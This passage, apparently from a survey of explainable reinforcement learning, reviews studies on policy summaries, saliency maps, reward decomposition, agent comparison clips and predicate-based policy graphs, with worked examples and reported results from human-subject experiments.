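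The model of an imitator, who predicts the agent's actions without considering its goals, is a *Gaussian random field*. It links every state to every other, with stronger links between more similar states, and the actions shown in the summary spread along these links to the remaining states. Suppose a new state has a similarity of 0.9 to a state where the agent brakes and 0.3 to one where it accelerates, and no other links. Braking gets a weight of 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3), or 75%, so the learner predicts that the agent will brake.

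The algorithm builds a summary for this learner one state at a time. At each step, it tries adding each remaining state and counts how many of the others the learner would then get wrong. It keeps the state that leaves the fewest errors. It can count the errors because it has access to the agent's real actions.

Lage and colleagues modelled the learner who infers rewards with maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a standard method. The algorithm looks for the smallest set of short trajectories that narrows down the possible rewards as far as the full policy would, then fills any remaining space with random trajectories. The calculation is the same as in the driving study's probabilistic model with distance by reward. That distance scored lowest of the three in the driving study, although the differences weren't quite statistically significant. Lage and colleagues may therefore have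 compared imitation with a fairly weak model of reward inference.

### The cost of assuming the wrong learner

Lage and colleagues tested both kinds of summary on both kinds of simulated learner, in three environments:

- a nine-by-nine grid of coloured tiles, where each of five colours carries a reward between −100 and 100;
- a small Pac-Man maze with one food pellet and one ghost;
- a simulator of HIV treatment, where the agent reads six blood measurements and gives the patient neither, either or both of two drugs.

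Results were nearly always best when the summary was matched to the learner. The table covers the summaries that Lage and colleagues later showed to people. It shows how often each simulated learner correctly predicted the agent's action in states outside the summary.

| Summary | Learner who imitates | Learner who infers rewards |
|---|---|---|
| HIV, built for imitation | 89% | 44% |
| HIV, built for reward inference | 76% | 91% |
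| Tiles, built for imitation | 63% | 20% |
| Tiles, built for reward inference | 24% | 91% |

With the coloured tiles, imitators and learners who inferred rewards both scored close to the 20% expected from guessing when given the summary built for the other, so neither summary would be a safe choice for a mixed audience of these simulated learners. With HIV treatment, imitators did fairly well with a summary built for reward inference, but learners who inferred rewards failed with one built for imitation. For a mixed audience, the HIV summary built for reward inference would therefore give the higher average accuracy unless more than 78% were imitators.

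These figures show the problem at close to its worst, because Lage and colleagues deliberately chose summaries that showed a clear benefit from matching. In Pac-Man, the learner who inferred rewards did about as well with a summary built for imitation as with its own. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues also found in *Toward Robust Policy Summarization* (2019) that some summaries work better than others with the wrong learner. In the HIV simulator, for example, imitators learned more from trajectories of two or three steps than from trajectories of four. For the tiles, however, none of the summaries worked with the wrong learner.

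### How people said they made their predictions

The human study had 147 participants. Each saw one summary, for either the tiles or HIV treatment, and predicted the agent's action in nine new states. Lage and colleagues disguised the names of the disease, the drugs and the blood measurements. Afterwards, participants described how they had made their predictions, and the researchers sorted the descriptions by type of reasoning.

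In the HIV task, 78% of participants described some form of imitation, such as looking for the example with the most similar blood results. Only one person reasoned about what a treatment was meant to achieve. Participants who saw the summary built for imitation predicted 45% of actions correctly, compared with 33% for those who saw the other summary and 25% expected from guessing.

The pattern was different for the tiles, where 27% of participants described working out a goal, for instance that the agent was always heading for blue, and 15% described imitation. The other descriptions were too vague to classify. The choice of summary made no difference to accuracy, which was 38% with one and 37% with the other. People who described a goal were right 66% of the time, and those who described imitation were right 27% of the time. This doesn't prove that looking for a goal is the better method,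 because people who happened to notice that the agent was heading for blue would both score well and mention a goal afterwards.

In the HIV task, the matched summary may also help less in general than these results suggest, because the nine test states were ones where matching mattered a lot. With the wrong summary, the simulated imitator's accuracy dropped from 67% to 33% on those states, but only from 89% to 76% across all unseen states.

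Even so, the study makes it hard to defend any single assumption about how learners reason. Each participant did only one of the tasks, so the study can't show whether individuals change their way of reasoning. But the mix of approaches clearly changed with the task, and people looking at the same tiles reasoned in different ways. Lage and colleagues suspect that people fall back on imitation when a subject is unfamiliar. If so, an HIV specialist and a patient might need different summaries of the same treatment program.

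People also noticed things that neither model included. Some thought the agent was trying to reach the centre of the screen, although the instructions said it responded only to colour. Others compared the overall shapes of the bar charts showing the blood results. Participants' accuracy was far below the 67% to 100% that simulated learners with matched summaries achieved on the test states. A model of the viewer therefore has to include what looks similar to a person, as well as how the person reasons.

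Reward inference can also mislead people who are looking for an agent's faults. Huang and colleagues' simulated car drove optimally for its weights. But if an agent pursued the same rewards and had never learned to handle lava, viewers who correctly worked out its goal would wrongly expect it to go round the lava. A summary built for imitation doesn't depend on the agent being competent, so it is safer for a flawed agent, provided that it includes the states where the agent goes wrong.

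### Teaching that responds to the learner

Later work has mostly tried to find out more about the individual learner. Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022), in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, chose each example to contradict what the learner probably expected at that point. Their delivery robot loses 1 point per move and 3 for crossing mud. When it makes a two-move detour around mud, the learner can tell that crossing mud loses points, but not how many, and may expect the robot to avoid mud however long the detour. The next example therefore shows the robot driving straight through mud that would take a four-move detour to avoid. The learner now knows that crossing mud loses the robot as many points as somewhere between two and four moves.

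Lee and colleagues compared these surprising examples with examples chosen without regard to the learner's expectations, in a study of 216 people. The surprising examples raised the share of correct answers from 37% to 44% on hard prediction tests but lowered it from 90% to 83% on easy ones. There was no significant difference overall. Learners also found the surprising examples more mentally demanding. The researchers suggest that the first few examples may have been too far from what people expected.

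The method could only estimate what the learner believed, because it didn't test anyone until the teaching was over. Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024) put tests between the lessons in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*. Their program keeps a large set of possible beliefs about the robot's rewards, each with a weight that it adjusts after every example and answer. Someone who gets a test wrong sees the correct route, then a simpler example aimed at the misunderstanding, then another test.

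The researchers measured learning by *regret*, the reward the robot would lose by following the route the learner predicted instead of its best one. Average regret was 0.24 with this method, 43% lower than the 0.42 with a fixed series of examples. A third group, which got tests and corrections but no extra examples, averaged 0.29, which wasn't significantly different from either. Each group had 68 people, who got a similar total number of examples and tests. Most of the benefit came from the harder of two tasks. Some of it may be due to practice, since the final assessment used the same kind of question as the tests, which the fixed series didn't include. People's ratings of their own understanding did not differ between the groups.

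This method adapts to what people believe about the rewards, but still assumes that they are thinking about rewards. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025) offers some support for that assumption. Of 25 people who had to explain their predictions or a robot's mistakes, 15 mostly reasoned about rewards and costs, and only two mostly copied earlier examples. Those who reasoned about rewards generally made the best predictions, but two people who copied are too few for a comparison. The robots moved on small grids with a few coloured features, much like the tiles that also led people to look for goals, so the result is weak evidence of how people would read a page of blood tests.

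Another option is to let people choose some of the examples themselves. In *Evaluating the Role of Interactivity on Improving Transparency in Autonomous Agents*, Qian and Unhelkar (2022) found that interactive teaching could shorten the time people needed to form an accurate picture of an agent, and that people preferred it. According to Lee and colleagues, the best results in that study came from combining examples people requested with examples the program selected. This suits the problem Lage and colleagues found, because someone who reasons by imitation can ask to see a similar case even if the program doesn't know how that person thinks.

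Tests during teaching could also show how a person reasons. A question like the one about the taxi on a quiet Sunday would distinguish the two kinds of learner, since one expects the route through town and the other the ring road. The program could then choose the remaining examples to suit the person's answer.

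## Clips with reasons added, and clips that compare two agents

A clip shows what an agent does, but viewers often have to guess why. If Pac-Man runs to a power pellet, it may do so for the points, for a chance to eat the ghosts afterwards, or to escape. Clips can also make two agents look alike, because competent agents tend to make the same choice in the moments that matter most. Admoni and colleagues addressed these problems by using a language model to describe each strategy in words. Other researchers keep the clips, or stills from them, and add either a display of the reasons for the agent's choice or a second agent in the same situation.

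### Which parts of the picture mattered

A *saliency map* is a heat map over the agent's view that highlights the parts that most influence its choice. Saulières lists three ways to make one. Researchers can alter part of the view and see how much the agent's output changes, calculate how sensitive the output is to each pixel, or read the map from an attention mechanism, which some networks use to give different weights to parts of the input.

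Suppose an agent gives "move left" a Q-value of 60. If erasing a ghost from the picture lowers that to 20 and erasing a cherry lowers it to 59, the map shows the ghost brightly and the cherry hardly at all. The viewer learns that the ghost mattered, but not whether the agent was fleeing it or hunting it.

Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, used a method that works backwards through the network from the Q-value of the chosen action. It divides that value among the neurons of the previous layer in proportion to what each contributed, and repeats this layer by layer back to the pixels. If a neuron has a share of 10 and its three inputs contributed in the ratio 6:3:1, they get 6, 3 and 1. In the middle layers, Huber and colleagues instead gave the whole share to the largest contributor, so that the resulting map highlights less of the maze.

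To check that the maps depended on what the network had learned, they also replaced its weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output end. The maps changed, but not enough when only the final layers were random. Those layers distinguish one action from another, so a map for "left" may look much like a map for "right".

### Splitting a Q-value into parts

*Reward decomposition* deals with motives more directly. The designer divides the reward into parts that people can understand, and the agent learns a separate Q-value for each. It then picks the action with the highest sum. For a car with rewards for speed and safety:

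Q(s, a) = Q_speed(s, a) + Q_safety(s, a)

Suppose safety points go up when the car keeps its distance and down when it has a near miss. Two cars each come up behind a slow lorry:

| Car and action | Speed | Safety | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car 1, overtake | 9 | −4 | 5 |
| Car 1, stay behind | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Car 2, overtake | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Car 2, stay behind | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Both cars overtake, and both rate overtaking 3 points above staying behind, so clips of the two would look the same. But Car 1 gains 6 points for speed and loses 3 for safety by overtaking, while Car 2 gains 1 for speed and 2 for safety. A passenger who sees these figures in a bar chart can also work out that Car 1 would stay behind the lorry if heavier traffic more than doubled its safety penalties for both overtaking and staying behind.

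The bars show the numbers the agent acts on, whereas a saliency map is a separate calculation that may misrepresent the network. The drawback is that the bars require an agent trained on the separate parts of the reward. However, in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon and colleagues found that a driving agent trained this way earned about as much reward as an ordinary one.

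### Better descriptions without better predictions

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested both kinds of explanation on 124 people, none of whom was majoring in computer science or had taken an AI course. They built a simple strategy game. At each decision, the agent must attack one of four objects, such as an enemy fort or a friendly town. One group saw only the game, a second also saw saliency maps, a third also saw reward bars, and a fourth also saw both.

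At each of 14 decision points, participants predicted what the agent would attack, then saw its choice and their group's explanation. At the end, they described the agent's method in writing. The researchers scored these descriptions on four basic ideas worth 25% each, with small adjustments for subtler points and errors.

People who saw both explanations wrote significantly better descriptions than those who saw neither (p = 0.005). Neither explanation alone significantly improved the descriptions. When the researchers pooled the groups, people who had seen reward bars did better than those who hadn't (p = 0.012), but the difference for saliency maps was not significant (p = 0.086).

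The reward bars also helped some participants find a fault in the agent. It predicted large penalties for harming its own side even when it was about to attack an enemy. During training it had sometimes acted at random, which included attacking friends, and its Q-values still factored in such attacks after the random actions had stopped. All eight participants who noticed the fault had seen the bars. Clips alone would probably not have revealed it, because the trained agent never seemed to attack a friend when it had another option.

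Explanations helped much less with prediction. Accuracy varied widely between decisions, and no group improved over the session. For four of the 14 decisions, at least 75% of the people with no explanation predicted correctly. When the agent made a counter-intuitive choice, such as attacking neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, no group did better than guessing.

At three other points, people with both explanations did worst and people with none did best. At one of these points, someone with no explanation correctly guessed that the agent would attack the weakest enemy, while some of those with both explanations tried to account for everything they had seen. The group with both ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined. An explanation can help people describe an agent without helping them predict its next move, and too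 much explanation can make their predictions worse.

### Choosing the clips or adding the maps

Anderson and colleagues chose the 14 decision points themselves, and every group saw the same ones, so their study can't show how much depends on which moments people see. Huber and colleagues separated the effect of the choice of moments from the effect of saliency maps by giving each of 133 people one of four kinds of summary. The clips came either from HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, which picks varied moments where the choice of action matters most, or from random points in the agent's games, and were shown with or without green saliency maps.

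The summaries covered three Pac-Man agents: one trained on the normal score, one rewarded only for eating power pellets, and one with an extra penalty for being caught by a ghost. Participants described each agent's strategy and selected up to three objects that mattered most to it. They gained a point for each correct object and lost up to a point for each wrong one. They then saw the agents in pairs and chose the better player.

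| Summary | Object score, all three agents | Chose the better agent |
|---|---|---|
| Random clips | 1.50 | 54% |
| Random clips with maps | 0.73 | 65% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips | 2.50 | 70% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips with maps | 2.55 | 71% |

Using HIGHLIGHTS-DIV raised the object score by 1.4 points and the share of correct agent choices by 11 percentage points, averaged over the summaries with and without maps. Adding maps lowered the object score by about 0.4 points and raised the share of correct choices by 6 percentage points, averaged over the two kinds of clip.

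The maps had no statistically significant effects. The closest to significance were the rise from 54% to 65% with random clips (p = 0.062) and the improvement in written descriptions with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips (p = 0.088). The benefit of HIGHLIGHTS-DIV was significant in three of four comparisons. The exception was the choice of agent when both groups had maps.

The maps didn't help in the object task, even though they had an advantage there. Pac-Man counted as a correct answer for every agent because all three relied on his position, which the maps showed directly. More people with maps mentioned this in their written descriptions, but most people's reasons didn't refer to the green highlighting. Some people in pilot studies also misread the highlighting, taking attention spread across the maze as a sign of a thoughtful agent when the agent hadn't learned what to look at.

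This may still have been a poor test of saliency maps. The agents differed in their goals, and Huber and colleagues acknowledge that the agents did not seem to look directly at the objects they were pursuing. Comparing agents that differed in what they looked at would have been a fairer test. Moving heat maps are also hard to follow, and the few participants who had studied AI or done AI research seemed to benefit more from them. But heat maps also came last in Towers and colleagues' goal test, so there is little evidence that they help ordinary users understand an agent.

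### Reading preferences from bars

Septon and colleagues used the same design but replaced the maps with reward bars. They ran it in a driving simulator with 127 people and in Pac-Man with 159. The driving agents earned different rewards for speeding up, changing lanes and keeping to the right. The Pac-Man agents gave different weights to ordinary pellets, power pellets and ghosts. For each pair of rewards, participants said which one the agent preferred, or that it had no preference.

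Bars significantly improved accuracy in both environments, whichever way the moments were chosen. Once people had bars, choosing the moments with HIGHLIGHTS made no significant difference overall. It may have helped when an agent's preference was slight, as with a driving agent that earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, or a Pac-Man agent that slightly preferred ghosts to ordinary pellets. The table shows how many people identified these two preferences:

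| What people saw | Speed over lane changes | Ghosts over pellets |
|---|---|---|
| Random clips | 18% | 12% |
| HIGHLIGHTS clips | 26% | 30% |
| Random moments with bars | 44% | 20% |
| HIGHLIGHTS moments with bars | 55% | 31% |

People guessing among the three answers would be right 33% of the time. By that standard, nothing worked for the Pac-Man agent, and clips alone seem to have misled people about the driver. The margins of error are wide, however.

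The study's results for bars look much stronger than Huber and colleagues' results for maps. But people who got bars saw still images instead of clips, because the bars change from one moment to the next. The study therefore compares clips with annotated stills, and doesn't show what bars would add to a clip.

The questions also covered the same categories as the bars, so participants could often answer by finding the tallest bar. Septon and colleagues concede that the method may have been "too suited" to the task. In Pac-Man, they had also worked out the correct answers partly by watching the agents' Q-values, which are the numbers the bars show. The results are good evidence that people can read a preference from a chart, but participants did not have to predict what the agent would do next.

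A tall bar in the chart can reflect many small rewards to come, so it doesn't show that the agent values each one highly. An ordinary pellet earned the Pac-Man agents 1 point and a power pellet earned 5, yet the agent with equal weights focused on ordinary pellets because the maze was full of them.

### Where two agents part ways

Adding reasons doesn't tell a buyer what a rival agent would have done in the same place. In *I Don't Think So*, Amitai and Amir propose an algorithm called DISAGREEMENTS that builds one summary from two agents:

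1. One agent, the leader, plays the game. At every step, the algorithm checks which action the other agent would choose.
2. If the actions differ, the other agent plays on from that state for a few steps while the algorithm records where it goes.
3. The algorithm rewinds to the point where they differed, and the leader continues its own game.
4. After ten games, the agents swap roles, because the leader determines which situations come up.

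This produces far more disagreements than anyone could watch, so the algorithm ranks them by how far the two continuations end up apart in value. It rescales each agent's Q-values to run from 0 to 1, since the two may be on different scales. The value of a state, V, is the sum of the two agents' ratings of it, where an agent's rating is its highest rescaled Q-value there. If s_L and s_D are the last states reached by the leader and the other agent:

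importance = |V(s_L) − V(s_D)|

Here are three possible disagreements in Frogger:

| What happens after the split | Ratings of leader's last state | Ratings of other agent's last state | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader nears a lily pad, the other faces a car | 0.9 + 0.8 | 0.3 + 0.2 | 1.2 |
| They pass a car on different sides and meet again | 0.6 + 0.6 | 0.6 + 0.6 | 0 |
| They part, and each rates its own position higher | 0.9 + 0.3 | 0.3 + 0.9 | 0 |

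Looking at the last states removes trivial disagreements like the one in the middle row. But if two agents have different goals and each rates its own last state highly, as in the bottom row, their ratings can cancel out, and the summary may omit the difference a buyer most needs to see. The ranking works best when both agents give the same last state a low rating.

The summary has five clips that show both agents, each marked by a coloured rectangle. To avoid repetition, the algorithm leaves out clips that share too many states or that begin or end in the same state.

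### Better at ranking agents than describing them

Amitai and Amir first tested the method on 74 people, who chose the better of two Frogger agents. The expert agent averaged 110,000 points, an agent that was poor at seeing cars averaged 55,000, and an agent with half the expert's training averaged 50,000. Half the conditions used DISAGREEMENTS, and the other half used a separate HIGHLIGHTS reel for each agent.

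People who saw DISAGREEMENTS did significantly better on all three pairs. Those who saw the separate reels had trouble picking out the expert, even though it scored about twice as much as the others. Their comments suggest that this was largely because of one clip, in which the expert hopped between logs and seemed indecisive. Viewers couldn't tell whether another agent would have done better there. A different reel might have misled them less, so the size of the advantage may not hold for other agents.

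In the second test, 45 people watched pairs of driving agents and said which agent gave more priority to a particular trait, such as keeping its distance. Each person used both DISAGREEMENTS and HIGHLIGHTS. DISAGREEMENTS did significantly better for one pair, but mostly because the HIGHLIGHTS reel for one agent happened to show it only in the bottom lane. For the other pair, DISAGREEMENTS had no significant advantage, and on one question it seemed to do worse. Its clips showed the more careful car with an empty lane ahead, where it could drive fast, so it looked less careful than the other car. These results fit the weakness in the ranking, which does not specifically favour clips that show each agent's priorities.

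The method also needs a simulator that can rewind and, like HIGHLIGHTS, a fixed list of actions. *Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries* extends the idea to robots with continuous movements by measuring how far the robots' behaviour diverges.

### Checking whether an update helped

The same approach can compare an agent with an earlier version of itself. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, had people correct an agent's moves in a small grid world over five rounds. In each round, the program chose the available policy that best matched the corrections as a candidate update. This policy didn't necessarily score higher. One group learned only that the agent had changed, and automatically continued with the new version. The others saw the old and new versions side by side on the same board, on a random board, or on the board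 where the two versions' scores differed most, and then accepted or rejected the update.

Clips from the board with the largest difference made people significantly better at telling whether an update had helped or harmed the agent. They also reduced people's tendency to assume that their feedback had helped. Solomon and colleagues chose the board using the true scoring rule, so the method doesn't rely on the agents' own ratings, but someone has to know what counts as a good result.

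A clip of a single striking board could still mislead. Suppose an update lowers the agent's score by 1 point on each of 17 boards and raises it by 10 points on an eighteenth. The clip would show the gain, although the agent's total score falls by 7 points. Showing the average change beside the clip would prevent this mistake.

### Did satisfaction follow performance?

Several of the studies also asked people how satisfied they were with what they saw. The table compares those ratings with how well people did in three of these studies.

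| Comparison | Test | Accuracy | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV or random clips | Pick the important objects | Higher with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | Higher with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV or random clips, no maps | Choose the better agent | Higher with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | No significant difference |
| Reward bars or HIGHLIGHTS clips | Identify preferences | Higher with bars | About the same |
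| DISAGREEMENTS or HIGHLIGHTS | Choose the better agent | Higher with DISAGREEMENTS | No significant difference |

Ratings matched performance in only one of these comparisons, Huber and colleagues' strategy task, where average satisfaction without maps was 3.63 out of 5 for HIGHLIGHTS-DIV and 3.17 for random clips. In Septon and colleagues' Pac-Man study, average ratings for HIGHLIGHTS clips and both sets of bars were all between 5.34 and 5.39 out of 7, although people with bars were much more accurate. People who used DISAGREEMENTS to choose between Frogger agents chose better than those who used separate reels, but were no more confident.

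## Rules and graphs built from yes-or-no facts about the situation

Viewers of clips, stills and bar charts have to work out the general rule themselves. Some researchers instead use a program to generate the rule. They describe each state by a few *predicates*, which are yes-or-no facts such as "the robot holds the key", and the program searches for the facts associated with each action.

In *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, Hayes and Shah (2017) built a system of this kind for robots that work alongside people. A co-worker can ask "When do you open the door?" or "What do you do when an obstacle is near?" and get a sentence in reply. Hayes and Shah demonstrated the system on hand-written controllers and on ones trained by reinforcement learning, with and without neural networks.

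### From eight situations to one sentence

Suppose a robot's designer chooses three predicates: the robot holds the key, it faces the door, and an obstacle is near. These give eight combinations. As the robot acts, the program translates each state into one of the eight and records the robot's action. In the codes below, 1 means yes and 0 means no.

| Code | Holds key | Faces door | Obstacle near | Action |
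|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | yes | yes | yes | open the door |
| 110 | yes | yes | no | open the door |
| 101 | yes | no | yes | step aside |
| 100 | yes | no | no | keep moving |
| 011 | no | yes | yes | step aside |
| 010 | no | yes | no | keep moving |
| 001 | no | no | yes | step aside |
| 000 | no | no | no | keep moving |

To answer "When do you open the door?", the program collects the codes for that action, 110 and 111. It shortens them with the *Quine-McCluskey procedure*, which engineers have used since the 1950s to simplify logic circuits. The procedure merges any two codes that differ in exactly one position and drops the fact in that position. 110 and 111 become 11–, which means the obstacle makes no difference. A template turns the result into "I open the door when I hold the key and I face the door."

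The codes for stepping aside are 001, 011 and 101. The first two merge into 0–1, and the first and third merge into –01. These can't be merged further, and the procedure has to keep both to cover all three original codes, because only 0–1 covers 011 and only –01 covers 101. The robot therefore answers that it steps aside when an obstacle is near and it doesn't hold the key, or when an obstacle is near and it doesn't face the door. A person would more naturally say "when an obstacle is near, unless I'm about to open the door".

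Hayes and Shah say that such descriptions help non-experts diagnose faults. In this example, the answer about opening the door doesn't mention obstacles. A co-worker might notice the omission and realise the robot would open the door on someone standing in front of it.

The procedure gives a single odd record as much weight as a thousand ordinary ones. If the robot once tried the door without the key, the procedure adds the code 010 to the list for opening. The answer then includes a second condition, "or when I face the door and no obstacle is near", which makes a single attempt sound like a habit. If the robot had tried the door at least once in all eight combinations, merging would eliminate every fact and the program would have no condition to report.

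### Drawing the whole policy as a graph

An answer about one action doesn't tell a co-worker what the robot will do next. *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Topin and Veloso, 2019) proposed *abstract policy graphs* to show this. Each point in the graph is a group of states that the agent treats alike, and each arrow gives the probability of moving to another group next. The graph is a *Markov chain*, meaning that the probability of each next step depends only on the current group.

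Their test environment is an imaginary factory. In a small version, the agent has to make product A from parts B and C. It also needs a C to make B, and making anything uses up its parts. The factory can make a part D as well, but A doesn't require it. The agent loses a point for every action except the one that completes A. Its best plan is to make C, B, another C and then A. Until A is finished, there are eight possible combinations of parts in stock, but the agent's behaviour depends on only two facts:

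| In stock | Agent makes | Next group |
|---|---|---|
| Neither B nor C | C | C only |
| C only | B | B only |
| B only | C | B and C |
| B and C | A | finished |

To find these groups, the algorithm first sorts the recorded states by action. "Make C" covers four states: B in stock or not, each with or without D. The algorithm then scores how much each fact matters within that set, using the value of a state, which is the future reward the agent expects from there:

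importance = |average value with the fact − average value without it| × √(p(1 − p))

Here p is the share of the states in which the fact is true. States with B in stock have a value of −1 and those without it have a value of −3, a difference of 2. Half the states have B, so B scores 2 × 0.5 = 1. D makes no difference to the values, so it scores 0. With a threshold of 0.5, the algorithm splits the set by B and ignores D. It keeps splitting the groups until no fact in any group scores above the threshold.

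Finally, it counts how often the agent moves from one group to another. If making B used up the C 80% of the time, the arrow from "C only" would split, with 80% going to "B only" and 20% to "B and C".

The method has two weaknesses. It assumes that the agent behaves similarly in states with similar values, but two states can be equally far from the goal and lead to it by different routes. The Markov chain also doesn't account for how the agent reached a group. If half the states in a group lead to X and half to Y, the graph gives X a probability of 50%, even if every agent that arrived from W goes to X. In Topin and Veloso's tests, predictions of later actions were consistently correct when the factory had no randomness. With randomness, they became gradually less accurate the further ahead they went.

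In a factory with 15 items and 32,768 states, the algorithm correctly classified facts as important or unimportant more than 93% of the time after seeing only 10% of the unfinished states, and 98.7% of the time after seeing 80%. The graphs also stayed small. As the factory grew from 32 states to more than a billion, the number of groups grew more slowly than the number of items. However, the algorithm used records covering half of all unfinished states, or about 268 million in the largest factory. A factory that runs on strict recipes also suits the method unusually well. Topin and Veloso considered only agents that always take the same action in a given state, and their user study was still under way when they published.

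### Labels for people without technical training

In *CAPS*, McCalmon, Le and colleagues (2022) try to make such graphs readable for people who know little about machine learning. They object that the groups in Topin and Veloso's graphs have no labels in words, and that the graphs can quickly become too large when an agent acts partly at random.

CAPS needs fewer than 500 steps of the agent's behaviour and a list of predicates written by the user. To group the states, it scatters artificial points evenly over the range of possible states and trains a decision tree to tell them from the real ones. The tree's branches mark out the regions where real states are concentrated, and each region becomes a group. Cutting the tree higher gives fewer, broader groups.

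CAPS picks the height that minimises the sum of the error in the groups' predicted values, the average mixture of actions within a group, and a penalty for each group. Suppose the penalty is 0.1 per group. Four groups with a value error of 2.0 and a mixture of 0.9 give a sum of 2.0 + 0.9 + 0.4 = 3.3. Eight groups might give 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.8 = 2.1, and sixteen might give 0.5 + 0.3 + 1.6 = 2.4, so CAPS would draw the graph with eight.

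CAPS then labels each group with the predicates that are true in more than a set share of the group's states. The user also specifies which predicates exclude each other, such as "moving fast" and "moving slowly", and CAPS joins these with "or". It joins other pairs with "and" if they are strongly correlated, and with "or" otherwise.

McCalmon and colleagues found that Hayes and Shah's method often produced no description for a group, especially with a lot of data. They suspect that a single contrary state can remove a predicate. In a pole-balancing game, Hayes and Shah's method produced nothing for one group, while CAPS described an upright pole with the cart on the left or in the middle, moving either way. But a threshold can leave rare cases out of the label. If 2 of a group's 100 states are beside lava, any threshold above 2% keeps lava out of the label.

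They tested CAPS with people on Mountain Car, a game in which a car must get out of a valley but is too weak to drive straight up the hill on the right. The CAPS graph shows the car varying its actions at the bottom until it gets high up the left slope. There it stops accelerating and lets its momentum carry it down and up the other side. CAPS outlines this group of states in red as critical because the agent hardly varies its action there. Huang and colleagues used the same entropy rule for single states.

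The study had 120 participants, recruited online. Each response concerned one of three frames from the game. People first picked the group in the graph that matched the frame, then learned the correct group and predicted the car's next action. Some saw no graph, and others saw a CAPS graph, an abstract policy graph, or an older type of graph that illustrates each group with a picture.

| What people saw | Responses | Correct group | Correct action | Both correct |
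|---|---|---|---|---|
| No graph | 33 | – | 3% | – |
| Abstract policy graph | 39 | 3% | 28% | 3% |
| Graph with pictures | 45 | 42% | 47% | 16% |
| CAPS graph | 46 | 78% | 87% | 70% |

The paper's abstract reports 80% for CAPS and 10% for the next best method, but those figures cover only the 20 slowest responses for each graph. The table's figures of 70% and 16% are better to quote and still show a large difference.

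Part of that difference comes from the labels, since neither of the other graphs had any text. The study is therefore strong evidence for labelling the groups but weak evidence for CAPS's way of forming them. The prediction task was also unusual. Random guessing among the car's three actions would be right about a third of the time, so a score of 3% means the frames showed moments where people's intuition was wrong. The second question mostly tested whether people could read an arrow in the graph, because everyone learned the correct group before predicting.

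McCalmon and colleagues also measured action agreement, and CAPS matched or beat the other two graph methods except in one grid world. This score doesn't measure how good the labels are, because CAPS forms its groups from the raw states and labels them in words afterwards. A reader has to find the right group from its label, and 22% of responses failed at that step.

*A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions* (Liu, McCalmon and colleagues, 2023) added "what if" questions. The program forces the agent to take a different action in a critical group, then reports how many steps the agent needs to finish and how likely it is to fail. For example, when the car follows its own policy from high on the left slope, it needs 47 more steps and has a 0% chance of failure. After asking three such questions, at least 68.2% of users felt more confident that they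 understood the agent. But Towers and colleagues found with Ms. Pac-Man that confidence is a poor guide to understanding. The failure estimates also require about 100,000 samples, far more than the graph itself does.

### Turning the sentences back into rules

A direct way to check a written summary is to follow it as instructions. Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) did this in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* for an updated version of Hayes and Shah's question-answering system. Four of the five authors work for the telecoms company Ericsson, and one test case is a simulated mobile network in which agents tilt the antennas of seven base stations up or down by one degree, or leave them alone.

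A user types a question such as "When will you uptilt?" A language model turns it into a database query, which retrieves the matching records from about 10,000 steps of the agent's behaviour. The language model has no further role. When the researchers also had language models write the summaries, the models left out information and made mistakes.

A clustering algorithm groups the retrieved records by similarity of state. Within each cluster, it keeps the most common combinations of facts until they cover 70% of the records, then reports the facts that all of these combinations share. Suppose a cluster has 100 records, of which 50 have low interference, low signal strength and a high tilt, and 25 have low interference, low signal strength and a low tilt. The other 25 each have a different combination of facts. The algorithm keeps the first two combinations, which cover 75% of the records.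 Because they differ in tilt, a template writes only "interference is low and signal strength is low".

To test the summary, the program collects the conditions for every action and uses them to choose actions. If a state fits the conditions for several actions, the program favours the one the agent took most often under those conditions. If a state fits none, the program uses the nearest condition.

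The researchers report accuracy, which is the same as action agreement, and the *F1 score*. F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) for each action as 2PR / (P + R). The researchers average it over the actions so that rare ones count as much as common ones. If an agent leaves the antenna alone in 90 of 100 states, the rule "always leave it alone" has an accuracy of 90%. Its F1 score is 95% for leaving the antenna alone and 0% for tilting it, an average of 47%.

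In the first comparison, each predicate had two levels, low and high.

| Environment | Hayes and Shah's method: accuracy | F1 | Clustering: accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole balancing | no explanation | – | 73.2% | 72.3% |
| Moon landing | 42.8% | 35.1% | 41.4% | 28.9% |
| Mountain Car | no explanation | – | 75.1% | 54.0% |
| Antennas | 72.0% | 60.2% | 72.6% | 52.4% |

The older method failed in two environments because every combination of facts occurred with the actions, so merging the combinations left nothing. Where it produced an answer, its F1 score was higher. These figures are averages over several settings, including some that worked badly for clustering.

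Finer predicates helped more than the choice of method. With the best clustering settings, using five levels, from "very low" to "very high", instead of two raised the average F1 score from 59.1% to 75.1% and the average number of conditions from about 15 to 20. Six levels did no better on F1, and seven did slightly worse. Hayes and Shah's method would scale poorly to this much detail because, by Terra and colleagues' formula, its computation grows in proportion to 3ⁿ/n for n predicates, which is about 5,900 for 10 predicates and 174 million for 20.

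Terra and colleagues also let the rules control the antennas and compared the reward with what the original agent earned.

| Rules in control | Levels | Accuracy | F1 | Share of the agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hayes and Shah's method | 2 | 72.0% | 60.2% | 95% |
| Clustering | 2 | 70.4% | 59.3% | 98% |
| Clustering, adjusted to raise F1 | 6 | 80.2% | 70.7% | 91% |

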